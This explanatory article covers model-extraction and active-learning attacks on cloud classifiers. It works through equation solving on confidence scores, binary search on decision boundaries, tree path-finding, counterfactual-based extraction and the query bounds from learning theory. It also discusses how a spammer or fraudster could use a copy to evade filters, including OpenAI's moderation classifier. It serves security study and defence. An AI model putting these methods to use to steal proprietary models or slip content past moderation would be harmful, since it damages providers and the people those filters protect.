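# Active-learning attacks on cloud machine-learning services and what they reveal about leakage through queries

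## How cloud classifiers answer queries and what can leak

In an active-learning attack on a cloud machine-learning service, an attacker tries to learn about a hidden model by sending it inputs, choosing each new one based on the earlier answers. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam. It runs on the cloud provider's computers, and outsiders see only the answers it returns. From those answers alone, an attacker may be able to build a working copy of the classifier or learn about the people whose records were used to train it.

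Long before cloud services existed, learning theorists studied learners that choose which inputs to have labeled. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and at a smaller firm, BigML, to stand in for a victim's, then copied those models by querying them. Later work has focused on how much each answer reveals and how much an attacker gains by choosing the queries. Both matter to providers deciding how to protect their models. A provider can trim answers that reveal too much, for instance by rounding them. Capping the number of queries offers little protection if well-chosen queries let an attacker succeed with very few.

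### The service and its answers

A prediction service hosts a model and returns its predictions for the inputs it receives. Tramèr and colleagues found a common arrangement across the industry in 2016. A model's owner uploaded a table of past cases with known outcomes, the provider trained a model on it, and other programs could then query the model through a web interface. Google and BigML let the owner charge other customers for each prediction. BigML also let users download a trained model, whereas Amazon and Google kept models on their own machines, and Google did not disclose which training algorithm it used. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same arrangement. Customers typically pay per query and use an interface that returns outputs for their inputs but reveals neither the model's architecture nor its parameters,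 the numbers set by training.

A query consists of one input and the classifier's answer. The answer can be a bare label, a label with a confidence score (the probability the model gives to that label), or scores for every possible label. The example below comes from AWS's *Configure inference output in generated containers*, part of the documentation for Autopilot, an Amazon cloud tool that trains classifiers automatically. The classifier has two labels, 1 and 0, and for this input it gives label 1 a probability of 0.9.

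| What the owner has switched on | What the customer receives |
|---|---|
| Label only (the default) | 1 |
| Label and its probability | 1, 0.9 |
| Label and all probabilities | 1, [0.9, 0.1] |

The middle row depends on how the owner trained the model. In Autopilot's other training mode, the single number is the probability of whichever class counts as positive, so the service could return 1 and 0.1 for the same input.

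Amazon's defaults differ between products. The linear learner, a simpler tool, returns a score and a label together. AWS's *Linear learner response formats* gives a sample response with a score of 0.4 and the label 0. The score measures how strongly the algorithm favours label 1. AWS's *Linear Learner Algorithm* explains that the score is a true probability only if the owner trained the model with certain objectives, one of which is the default. The algorithm sets the cut-off between the two labels from a sample of validation data, so it need not be 0.5. Because scores and labels are returned together, an outsider who collects enough pairs can also work out roughly where the cut-off lies.

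Google's image classifiers return class names with confidence scores. The sample answer in Google Cloud's *Get inferences from an image classification model* gives one picture "cat" at 0.7 and "dog" at 0.5. These add up to more than one, so they are separate confidences, not shares of a total. Some services return scores with far more digits, such as OpenAI's free classifier, which screens text and images for harmful content. The sample answer in OpenAI's *Moderation*, for a single frame of a war film, contains a true-or-false flag and a score for each of thirteen categories, with violence at 0.8599265510337075.

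Of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues compared in 2016, only the open-source PredictionIO withheld confidence scores. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2019), Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that Google, Amazon and Microsoft still returned these scores for ordinary classifiers. For decision trees, which classify an input by a series of branching tests, Google and Microsoft also returned the leaf, the end of the branch that the input followed.

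A label from a two-way classifier carries at most one bit of information. From a score, the customer can also see how close the decision was. Honest customers want this information. A bank, for example, may want to send a case scored 0.51 to a human reviewer and let one scored 0.99 through. Providers would therefore make the service worse by dropping scores.

### What can leak and who wants it

An outsider who queries a model may learn how it behaves or learn facts about its training data.

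In model extraction, the attacker uses the service's answers to copy the behaviour of the target model, the hidden model behind the service. The copy need not have the same parameters. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that for common neural networks no attacker could recover the exact parameters from answers alone, because doubling all the numbers feeding into one unit and halving the numbers leading out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. At best, an attacker can build a functionally equivalent copy, one that agrees with the target model on every possible input.

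Membership inference and model inversion are attacks on the training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether it was in the training set. The answer can itself be sensitive. The US standards institute NIST (2025) observes that if the training set came from a study of people with a rare disease, membership reveals that a person has the disease. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) applied the attack to black-box classifiers, including ones trained with Amazon's and Google's services.

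In model inversion, the attacker starts without a record and tries to reconstruct what training inputs look like. One version searches for the input to which the model gives the highest probability for a chosen class. NIST notes that this yields a representative of the class that resembles the training examples but is not one of them. The result can still expose an individual when each class is one person, as in the face recogniser that made the attack well known. A blurred composite of someone's photographs can identify them even if it matches no single photograph.

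Extracting a model can also reveal its training data. Tramèr and colleagues examined kernel logistic regression, a type of classifier whose formula includes some of its training examples, so recovering the model also recovers approximations of those examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by looking up the most similar stored records, can reveal its data more directly. Amazon's version returns only a label by default, but customers can request more detail, which according to AWS's *kNN inference formats* includes the distances to the closest records and their labels. A distance of zero would strongly suggest that the queried record is in the stored data.

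Tramèr and colleagues name three motives for extraction. The most obvious is to save money. A customer who expects to make many queries can use a limited number of them to build a copy, then use the copy for free. Where a service recovers the cost of training through later prediction fees, a customer can also have a model trained on a large data set, extract it with a few queries and avoid those fees. The second motive is to learn about private training data, since many attacks of that sort work better when the attacker can inspect the model's parameters, which a copy makes possible. The third is evasion. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test messages against it in private until one gets through, and attackers can do the same with malware and network intrusions.

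OpenAI's moderation classifier is free, so nobody needs to copy it to save on fees, but someone who wants to get harmful material past it has good reason to study its answers. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so a copy would also go out of date.

### Accuracy and fidelity

The motives call for different copies. Accuracy is the share of inputs a model labels correctly. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy and the target model give the same label, right or wrong:

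fidelity = (inputs on which both models give the same label) ÷ (all inputs tested)

Suppose a spam filter labels only 60 of 100 test emails correctly, and an attacker builds a copy that gives the same label as the filter on 95 of them. The copy's fidelity is 95 per cent, but its accuracy is between 55 and 65 per cent because it repeats nearly all of the filter's mistakes. Another attacker builds a copy that labels 90 emails correctly. This copy is a much better spam filter, but its fidelity is at most 70 per cent, because it must correctly label at least 30 emails that the original gets wrong, and it disagrees with the original on each of them.

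A copy of a classifier can be judged by its accuracy, meaning how often it is right, or by its fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the original, including on mistakes. Someone who wants a free spam filter should prefer the more accurate copy, while a spammer should prefer the more faithful one, because the original's mistakes let spam through. Jagielski and colleagues call these two motives theft and reconnaissance, and they argue that fidelity had received too little attention. Fidelity also matters for membership inference, which works better when the copy closely reproduces the target model's confidence. Accuracy and fidelity coincide when the target model is perfect, and they conflict more as its error rate rises.

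A fidelity figure also depends on which inputs the tester used. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on data resembling the training set and on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model would accept. A copy can do well on the first and badly on the second, because real emails or photographs are only a small fraction of possible inputs. An attacker who wants to avoid fees cares about realistic inputs, but a functionally equivalent copy must match the target on every input. Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" to mean agreement with the target model, which is fidelity.

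*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines an attack as successful at level (t, q) if it uses at most q queries to produce a copy whose fidelity on a set of validation inputs is at least t. The number q is the attacker's query budget, the most queries that the attacker can afford or that the provider will allow. Almost any claim about extraction needs both numbers, since 99 per cent fidelity after a thousand queries is a stronger result than the same fidelity after a billion.

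### Choosing the queries

Active learning lets an attacker learn more from a limited number of queries. The attacker trains a rough copy of the model on a few answers, sends the service the inputs on which the copy is least sure, and retrains the copy with the new answers included. If the copy is already confident about an input, the service will probably return the expected label, which would improve the copy little. The unsure cases lie near the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's label changes, and the attacker needs to locate that boundary.

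In *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018) ran this loop against a live DatumBox service that classified text as subjective or objective. The service returned only labels and allowed 1,000 free calls a day. The researchers collected labels for 200 tweets, trained a small neural network on half of them and kept the other half for testing. This first copy disagreed with the service on about a third of the test tweets. They then ran up to 2,000 new tweets through the copy, which used no queries, and sent DatumBox only those whose scores fell near the copy's cut-off. After 1,007 such queries, the retrained copy disagreed with the service on about 19 per cent of the test tweets. A copy trained on the same number of randomly chosen tweets disagreed on about 31 per cent.

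The comparison probably overstates the advantage of active learning. The test set had only 100 tweets, and in the smallest trial, with 224 extra queries, the two methods differed by three tweets. The random learner also hardly improved between 100 and 1,107 training tweets, although in a separate run with 5,000 random tweets the same researchers got disagreement below 13 per cent. Perhaps they had not tuned the random learner for the medium-sized sample.

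Random picking of this kind is passive learning, because the learner chooses its inputs without regard to earlier answers and could send them all in one batch. The tweet attack used pool-based selection, in which the learner picks the most useful inputs from a stock of unlabelled ones. In a variant called stream-based sampling, inputs arrive one at a time and the learner must decide whether to query each one as it comes. In query synthesis, the learner has no stock and can invent any input, including ones that would never occur in real life.

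Query synthesis was awkward for the original users of active learning, who paid human experts to label data. A person may have no sensible label for a meaningless smear halfway between a 3 and an 8, but a hosted classifier will return one anyway. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore argue that query synthesis best fits the attacker's situation, since the attacker can send unnatural inputs and needs no prior knowledge of the training data. They also formally treat extraction as a case of active learning.

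Real services restrict this freedom somewhat. Many convert the raw input into numerical features before passing it to the model, for example by counting the words in a text, and Tramèr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can set those features directly from attackers who can only submit raw inputs. An attacker limited to raw inputs may know exactly which combination of features to query but still have to find a text that produces it. Attacks on large image classifiers have tended to rely on a stock of real pictures. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, assumed an attacker who had part of a public collection of 1.3 million images and was attacking a model trained on a billion.

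How much the choice of inputs matters depends heavily on what the service returns. For logistic regression, a common classifier, each precise confidence score gives the attacker one linear equation in the model's unknown parameters. Tramèr and colleagues solved these equations using random inputs, with no adaptive choice. When the service returned only labels, their attacks, which included a generalised version of an older adaptive search, needed up to 100 times as many queries.

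## What learning theory proves about learning from chosen queries

Suppose a lender's service uses one number, the applicant's income scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and approves every application above a hidden cut-off. It returns only "yes" or "no". An attacker who can choose the inputs starts with 0.5. If the answer is "yes", the cut-off is below 0.5; otherwise it is 0.5 or higher. The attacker then queries the midpoint of the remaining half. Each answer halves the interval that could contain the cut-off, so after ten queries the interval is 1/1,024 wide, a little under 0.001.

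An attacker who queries random incomes has to wait for some to fall close to the cut-off. If incomes are spread evenly over the range, one in a thousand lands in the thousandth of the range just above the cut-off, and after 1,000 random queries there is still a 37 per cent chance that none has. The gap between random queries and binary search grows with the precision the attacker wants. Narrowing the cut-off's location from a thousandth of the range to a millionth takes ten more queries by binary search and on the order of a million random ones.

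*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) gives the query complexity of this problem as proportional to 1/ε for passive learning and to log(1/ε) for active learning, where ε is the error that the learner will tolerate. Theorists call this an exponential saving. The attacker doesn't need to invent inputs, because an attacker who has 8,000 real incomes can sort them and run the binary search on the sorted list, which takes about 13 queries.

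### From one feature to many

Most classifiers combine many features. A halfspace multiplies each of d features by a weight, adds the results and picks a label based on whether the total is above or below a cut-off. The inputs whose total equals the cut-off form a flat surface called the decision boundary.

Passive learning of a halfspace takes roughly d/ε random labelled inputs, where d is the number of features and ε is the error, a classic result recounted by Chandrasekaran and colleagues. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general rule that the number of queries passive learning needs grows with a power of 1/ε and with the VC dimension of the class of classifiers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Active learning can learn a halfspace from roughly d log(1/ε) labels. For 64 features and an error of 1 per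 cent, the formulas give 6,400 labels for passive learning and about 425 for active learning. For an error of 0.01 per cent, they give 640,000 and 850. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures show how the number of labels grows and are not forecasts.

The lower query count assumes that a halfspace produces the labels and that the service returns them unaltered. The inputs must also follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a d-dimensional Gaussian, and the boundary must pass through the centre of the data, so that the two labels occur equally often. Classifiers for rare events, such as fraud, violate this last condition.

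Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, studied boundaries that lie off centre. Take a fraud detector that flags one transaction in 10,000. An attacker choosing from a pool of ordinary transactions will send about 10,000 of them before the first flag. That flagged example gives little help in finding another, because random points in a space of many dimensions lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre. The attacker needs about d flagged examples, where d is the number of dimensions, before their average points towards the flagged region. Collecting them takes about d times 10,000 queries, roughly as many as passive learning needs. The paper proves that no way of choosing queries from a pool does substantially better, unless the pool is exponentially large in d.

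Query synthesis does better. For Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about 1/p queries to find examples of the rarer label, where p is that label's share of the data. It then needs a further number of queries proportional to d and to a power of log(1/ε). The attacker therefore searches once instead of d times. An attacker who already has a few random examples of the rarer label can skip the search, and a fraudster whose payments have bounced may well have some. If the service's answers are noiseless, the attacker can also send extreme inputs, such as a payment of a billion pounds, and get one flagged almost at once. Diakonikolas and colleagues warn that even slight noise in the answers stops this from working.

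### When choosing saves little

For some classes of classifier, no choice of queries helps much. Suppose a service answers "yes" only inside an interval so narrow that it covers just one of 1,000 possible inputs. Each "no" rules out one input, so the attacker may have to try nearly all of them. Wang and Dughmi state that for intervals, neither choosing inputs from a pool nor inventing them brings an exponential saving.

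Invented inputs do help with halfspaces, even in an arrangement designed to be hard. Wang and Dughmi place the pool's inputs on a convex curve, such as a circle. A straight line can cut off any one of them, so an attacker limited to the pool must check them one by one, as with intervals. An attacker who can invent inputs can instead query a point far to the right of the circle. Lines that cut off an input on the right of the circle label this point "yes", and lines that cut off an input on the left label it "no". The answer removes about half the candidates, so the attacker can again use binary search.

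For pools, theorists know exactly when an exponential saving is available. Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang proved in 2015 that it exists when the class's star number is finite. The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs for which some classifier has, for each input, a variant in the class that differs from it on that input and no other in the set. This number is infinite for intervals and for halfspaces with two or more features. Nobody has found a corresponding test for invented queries. Wang and Dughmi rule out one natural candidate with a class built from functions with four straight pieces. Someone who already knew the target could confirm its labels on any finite set of inputs with two queries, but every learner without that knowledge needs a number of queries that grows as a power of 1/ε.

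These are worst-case results, which take the hardest target at each level of error. An attacker has better prospects against any one fixed target. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) cites a 2010 proof by Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan that active learning always needs fewer labels than passive learning asymptotically, once the tolerated error is small enough. For example, if the target is an interval that covers a tenth of the line, about ten random queries find a point inside it, and two binary searches then locate its ends. A provider whose model belongs to a hard class therefore cannot conclude that its model is hard to copy.

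### How much one answer can carry

A counting argument gives a minimum number of queries for any attack. If a service returns one of k labels, q queries can produce at most k^q different sequences of answers. An attacker who follows a fixed procedure ends up with at most one copy for each sequence, so telling N possible models apart requires k^q to be at least N. Equivalently, each answer provides at most log₂(k) bits, and the attacker needs log₂(N) bits in all. For example, finding a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 means choosing among about 1,000 possibilities, which takes at least ten yes-or-no queries.

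Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a proof that describing a halfspace over d features to within error ε takes on the order of d log(1/ε) bits. With 64 features and an error of 0.0001, that is about 850 yes-or-no answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed about 900 queries in an experiment of this size, so their attack had little room for improvement.

An answer carries a full bit only if "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. Binary search makes them equally likely at every step. If the attacker instead queries a random income far above the likely cut-off, the answer is almost certain to be "yes", and the attacker learns almost nothing. For the narrow interval with 1,000 possible positions, the first answer is "no" with probability 0.999 and carries about 0.011 bits on average. At that rate, ten bits would take close to 900 queries.

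Confidence scores raise the ceiling considerably:

| What the service returns | Most bits per answer |
|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 1 |
| One of 1,000 labels | 10.0 |
| One score rounded to two decimals | 6.7 |
| One score with six decimals | 19.9 |
| One score with sixteen decimals | 53.2 |

OpenAI's sample moderation answer, whose violence score has sixteen decimals, is an example of the last row. Real answers carry less information than the maximum, because an attacker can often guess the leading digits and the trailing ones may reflect only rounding inside the computer. Still, the table helps explain why Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries when a service withheld its scores. It also shows that a score rounded to two decimals can carry several times as much information as a label alone.

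### Extraction as a learning problem

Chandrasekaran and colleagues connected this theory to attacks by defining model extraction as a formal experiment. A server holds a target model f* from a class F that the attacker knows, such as all halfspaces with 64 features. The experiment fixes an error measure and a tolerance ε in advance. The attacker sends an input x, receives the label f*(x), and chooses the next input based on the answers so far. After at most q queries, the query budget, the attacker outputs a copy of the model, and the attack succeeds if the copy's error is at most ε. An attack on the class F has complexity q and confidence γ if it succeeds with probability at least γ for every f* in F.

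Equation solving, which Tramèr and colleagues used on confidence scores, can be a perfect attack under this definition. A linear regression model returns a weighted sum of d features plus a constant, so an attacker can recover it with ε = 0 and γ = 1 by querying d + 1 suitably different inputs.

For classifiers that return only labels, the central result is that any query-synthesis learner is also an extraction attack (Observation 1 in Chandrasekaran et al.). If the learner reaches error ε with probability at least 1 − δ after q queries, an attack exists with query complexity q and confidence 1 − δ.

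An attacker can run the learner's program, sending each input x that the program queries to the server and passing back the answer. The server returns f*(x), as a teacher who knew f* would. The program therefore runs as it would in the learning problem and produces a good enough copy with the same probability. This argument depends on the learner making up its own inputs, since an attacker may have no pool of realistic ones.

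Conversely, an attack that works against every model in a class is a learner for that class, so lower bounds on query synthesis, such as the 850 answers above, apply to every attacker who sees only labels. Old learning algorithms can also be used as attacks without modification. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point to a 1993 algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour that learns decision trees over yes-or-no features. The number of queries it needs grows polynomially with the number of features, the size of the tree and 1/ε.

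Dana Angluin developed the theory of learning from queries in the late 1980s, showing that a learner can identify any regular set, meaning a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise, by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular string belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner guesses the whole set and asks whether the guess is correct. Querying a classifier amounts to making a membership query, and theorists also use "membership query" as another name for query synthesis. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no commercial service that answered equivalence queries.

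Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek applied learning from chosen queries to security in 2005. Their attack on linear classifiers finds the weights with line searches, an adaptive method that Tramèr and colleagues later generalised. It needs on the order of d log(1/(aε)) queries, where a is the smallest weight as a fraction of the length of the weight vector. A feature with a tiny weight makes the attack longer because its value has to change a great deal before the label changes. The query complexity of the halfspace algorithms that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used does not depend on the smallest weight.

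### Deliberately wrong answers

A provider might try to hinder these attacks by occasionally returning a wrong label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that such random errors only slow the attacker down. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability at most ρ < 1/2, and some learner needs q₀ queries when every answer is right. The attacker runs this learner but sends each of its inputs r times and keeps the most common label.

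Out of r answers, at least (1 − ρ)r should be right on average. The majority is wrong only if the number of right answers drops to r/2 or lower, a shortfall of at least (½ − ρ)r. The Chernoff bound, which limits how far a count of independent chance events is likely to stray from its average, puts the probability of such a shortfall at no more than

exp(−r(½ − ρ)²/2) = exp(−r(1 − 2ρ)²/8)

The attacker has to get q₀ majorities right, and the chance that any of them fails is at most q₀ times this figure. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for r gives

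r = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q₀/δ)

The whole attack takes r × q₀ queries. The learner may also fail with probability δ, so the attack has confidence 1 − 2δ.

For a learner that needs 900 queries, with ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the factor 8/(1 − 2ρ)² is 200 and the logarithm of 18,000 is about 9.8. The attacker sends each input to the server about 1,960 times, which takes about 1.76 million queries in total and gives a confidence of 0.90. This is an upper bound on what the attacker needs. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper form of the Chernoff bound, reduces the repetitions to 490 per input and the total to about 441,000. Learners designed for noisy labels avoid most of the repetition. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used one at this noise level and needed fewer than 37,000 queries.

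The derivation treats repeated answers as independent, so simple repetition fails if the server always gives the same wrong label for the same input. It also fails if the server is wrong at least half the time on the inputs an attacker needs, usually those near the boundary. Being wrong that often on every input would make the service useless to honest customers. With many labels, even frequent errors may not hide the right one. If a service with 100 labels is wrong 60 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly, the right label still comes up 40 per cent of the time and each wrong one about 0.6 per cent.

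Some services might pick the label at random according to the model's own probability, so that an input scored 0.7 gets a "yes" seven times in ten. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) analyses learners that receive such random labels and may repeat their queries. In one example, binary search with repeated queries finds the region where the probability changes, and a fixed number of further labels are enough to fit the curve there. Passive learning of the same model can take exponentially more labels.

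The lower bounds are less favourable to attackers when labels are imperfect. Let ν be the error rate of the best classifier in the class, and let ε now be the extra error the learner will tolerate beyond ν. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite proofs that on some distributions a passive learner needs at least about d(ν + ε)/ε² labels and an active learner at least about dν²/ε². With 64 features, ν at 10 per cent and ε at 1 per cent, the formulas give 70,400 labels for the passive learner and 6,400 for the active one. Halving ε roughly quadruples both numbers, so active learning saves a roughly constant factor rather than an exponential one.

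This is compatible with Proposition 1. On the distributions used to prove the lower bound, the labels that matter are nearly random, so 1 − 2ρ shrinks in proportion to ε and the number of repeated queries needed grows as 1/ε². An attacker may face similar conditions without deliberate noise, for example when copying a decision tree with a halfspace, because no halfspace fits all the answers.

### Gaps between the theorems and real services

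Chandrasekaran and colleagues judge a copy of a halfspace by its geometric error, the distance between the copy's weight vector and the original's when both have length one. An attacker can use this measure without knowing the real data, but customers care about how often the copy and the original disagree on real inputs.

Suppose a model has two features and the copy's boundary is rotated 0.1 radians (just under six degrees) from the original's, which gives a geometric error of about 0.1. The two models disagree only on inputs in two thin wedges between the boundaries. If inputs lie evenly in all directions, about 3 per cent fall in the wedges. But real inputs may be distributed differently, and the copy's error rate on them could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that geometric error often has no direct relation to the error that matters in use.

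Wang and Dughmi show that some such gap is unavoidable. An attacker who knows nothing about the distribution of real inputs cannot guarantee a low error on them, because they might all lie where the attacker has not queried. In their version of query synthesis, the learner therefore also receives unlabelled samples of real data. Without such data, Observation 1 guarantees only that the attacker's copy is close in the geometric sense.

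The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the target model's class, which providers do not always disclose. Deep neural networks are a bigger gap in the theory. The learners described here track which candidate models remain consistent with the answers and choose queries that shrink this set quickly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a query's effect on this set is very hard to analyse for deep networks, and they proved no query bound for them. In 2026 Wang and Dughmi still described the theory of query synthesis as much less developed than the theory of pool-based active learning, especially for nonlinear classes.

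### Services that explain their answers

Some services return counterfactual explanations as well as labels and scores. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would have changed the decision, such as "your loan would have been approved if your income had been £2,000 higher". *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) links the spread of these explanations to transparency rules like Article 13 of the EU's AI Act. The explanations are valuable to an attacker because the altered input lies on the decision boundary, which label-only attackers use most of their queries to look for.

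If the model is linear, a single counterfactual explanation can be enough to reconstruct its boundary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves this for services that use straight-line distance to decide which change is smallest. The shortest path from an input to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the step from the input to its counterfactual is parallel to the weight vector. Suppose the hidden boundary is 2x₁ − x₂ = 3, and the attacker submits (3, 0) and gets back (1.8, 0.6). The difference is (−1.2, 0.6), which is proportional to (2, −1), and the only line with those weights through (1.8, 0.6) is 2x₁ − x₂ = 3. One ordinary query then shows which side of the line gets "yes".

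The proof covers every distance measure that is differentiable, meaning smooth enough for the step to fix the direction of the weights. Two common measures, the largest change to any feature and the sum of the changes, are not differentiable. With the largest-change measure, the service in the example answers (3, 0) with (2, 1), moving both features by the same amount, which shows the sign of each weight but not its size. A second explanation, which takes (−1, 1) to (1, −1), gives another point on the boundary, and the boundary is the line through the two returned points. For d features, Otto and colleagues prove that d + 1 well-chosen explanations are enough as long as the first input does not lie on the boundary. A model with 64 features therefore takes 65 explanations to recover exactly, whereas the counting argument requires about 850 labels to approximate it. The results also apply to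 logistic regression.

Providers sometimes offer robust counterfactuals, which lie a little beyond the boundary so that a small change in the input does not reverse the decision again. Otto and colleagues find that these protect the model better, because the attacker must also get a label for each input submitted. If the attacker knows the safety margin, one robust counterfactual and one label are still enough under a differentiable measure. Under the other measures the attacker needs d + 1 of each, twice as many queries as with ordinary counterfactuals.

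These proofs assume that the service finds the exact smallest change and can alter every feature freely. Real services often use approximate methods, and some features, such as age, cannot change. Otto and colleagues leave both cases to future work.

Learning theory also shows what an attacker can deduce from answers to queries that nobody chose strategically. If a linear model with one feature answers "no" at 0.2 and "yes" at 0.6, it must answer "no" to every input below 0.2 and "yes" to every input above 0.6. With more features, an attacker can check whether past answers already determine the label of a new input by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. A provider could run the same check on a customer's query log to see how much of the model's output the customer can already predict.

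Decision trees have jagged boundaries, so one counterfactual explanation reveals only one cut. In Khouna and colleagues' method, the attacker submits the centre of the input space and asks for the nearest counterfactual. If the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the answer is (0.5, 0.4), the tree must split the second feature at 0.4. The attacker divides the space there and repeats the procedure in each part. When a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label and the attacker can move on. The finished copy agrees with the target on every possible input. The method works only if the service lets customers restrict the search for counterfactuals to a region they choose.

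The number of queries it needs can grow quickly with the number of features. In the worst case, two features with nine splits each produce a grid of 100 rectangles, and Khouna and colleagues' formula gives 199 queries. An all-knowing attacker, who needs only to confirm a tree with the same number of splits, would need 37. With three such features, the numbers rise to 1,999 and 55. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that works by dividing up the space has a lower worst-case ratio of its queries to the all-knowing attacker's.

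The trees that Khouna and colleagues trained on public data sets were much easier to copy than trees in the worst case. On data sets including records of incomes and criminal defendants, their method needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which needs the service to reveal the leaf that each input reaches. It also copied random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, and the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest. Khouna and colleagues attribute this slower growth to redundancy, since a large forest may be equivalent to a much smaller tree.

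Earlier attacks used explanations less directly. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained a copy on the labels and counterfactuals a service returned, and reported high fidelity with small query budgets but no guarantee of an exact match. When Khouna and colleagues reran this kind of attack, it worked better with approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied and did not all lie next to the boundary. A provider that switched to approximate explanations would remove the attacker's guarantee of a perfect copy but might make the older attack more effective.

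## Laboratory attacks on simple classifiers

Linear models and decision trees are among the simplest classifiers that cloud services host, and businesses still rely on them. Banks favour linear models partly because, as Otto and colleagues note, financial regulators want decisions that a lender can explain and document. Simple classifiers also suit laboratory tests of extraction, in which a researcher trains a target model on public data, hides it behind an interface that only answers queries, tries to copy it through queries, and compares the copy with the original. Tramèr and colleagues ran a broad set of these tests in 2016, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues reran several of them in 2019 with newer active-learning methods.

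### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. For an input x with d features, the model computes w·x + β, where w holds one weight per feature and β is a constant, and returns the score

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Anyone who sees p can undo the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

Each score therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and β. An attacker who sends d + 1 inputs that produce independent equations can solve them to recover the whole model.

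Take a model with two features, w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5, and three queries:

| Input | Score returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. Scores with only four decimals are enough to recover all three numbers to within about 0.001. None of the three inputs depended on an earlier answer.

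Tramèr and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of six data sets with two classes and recovered every model from d + 1 scores, where d is the number of features. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested, both held-out records and random points, and their probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. The attacks took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, for a data set on mushrooms with 112 features. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the size of the training set, so a model trained on a million records takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a thousand with the same features.

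With more than two labels, a service usually returns a score for each. A softmax model, the standard extension of logistic regression, has separate weights and a separate constant for every label. It computes e^(wᵢ·x + βᵢ) for each label i and divides by the sum over all labels. Tramèr and colleagues used the scores to set up a system of non-linear equations and searched by computer for parameters that fitted them. One target predicted a person's race, in five categories, from census records with 105 features, and so had 530 parameters. With 265 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 99.96 per cent of held-out records, and with 530 queries it agreed on all of them. Across all their multiclass data sets, one query per parameter was enough for a perfect copy, an average of 260 queries and at most 650.

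In principle, softmax models need fewer still. Dividing one label's score by another's cancels the shared sum:

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (βᵢ − βⱼ)

This equation is linear again, and only the differences between labels affect the model's answers. With exact scores, 106 queries would therefore determine the census model. The shortcut fails for services that score each label separately and then rescale the results to add up to one. Equation solving also works on small neural networks, but it takes more queries.

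### Following paths through a decision tree

A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each leaf, and gives every input in a region the same label and score. Because the output is constant within a region, the attacker has no equation to solve. But if each leaf returns a unique score, the score identifies the leaf. Tramèr and colleagues based their path-finding attack on this.

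They illustrate it with a tree that uses two features, Size, which runs from 0 to 100, and Color, which can be red, blue, green, yellow or orange. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker sends a red input of Size 50. The answer identifies leaf 2.
2. Keeping the colour red, the attacker sends Size 0 and Size 100. The answers identify leaves 1 and 5, so the tree splits on Size somewhere below 50 and somewhere above it.
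3. A binary search between 0 and 50 finds that the answer changes at 40, and another between 50 and 100 finds a change at 60. Red inputs reach leaf 2 when their Size is above 40 and no higher than 60.
4. The attacker returns to Size 50 and tries the other colours. All of them lead to other leaves, with yellow and orange sharing one, so leaf 2 accepts only red.
5. The attacker now has the full rule for leaf 2 and at least one input that reaches each of the other leaves found so far. Repeating the procedure from those inputs uncovers more leaves, until no new ones appear.

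Each of the two binary searches takes 16 queries to locate a split to within 0.001, so the first leaf takes about 40 queries. In the worst case, the total number of queries grows in proportion to the number of features and to the square of the number of leaves.

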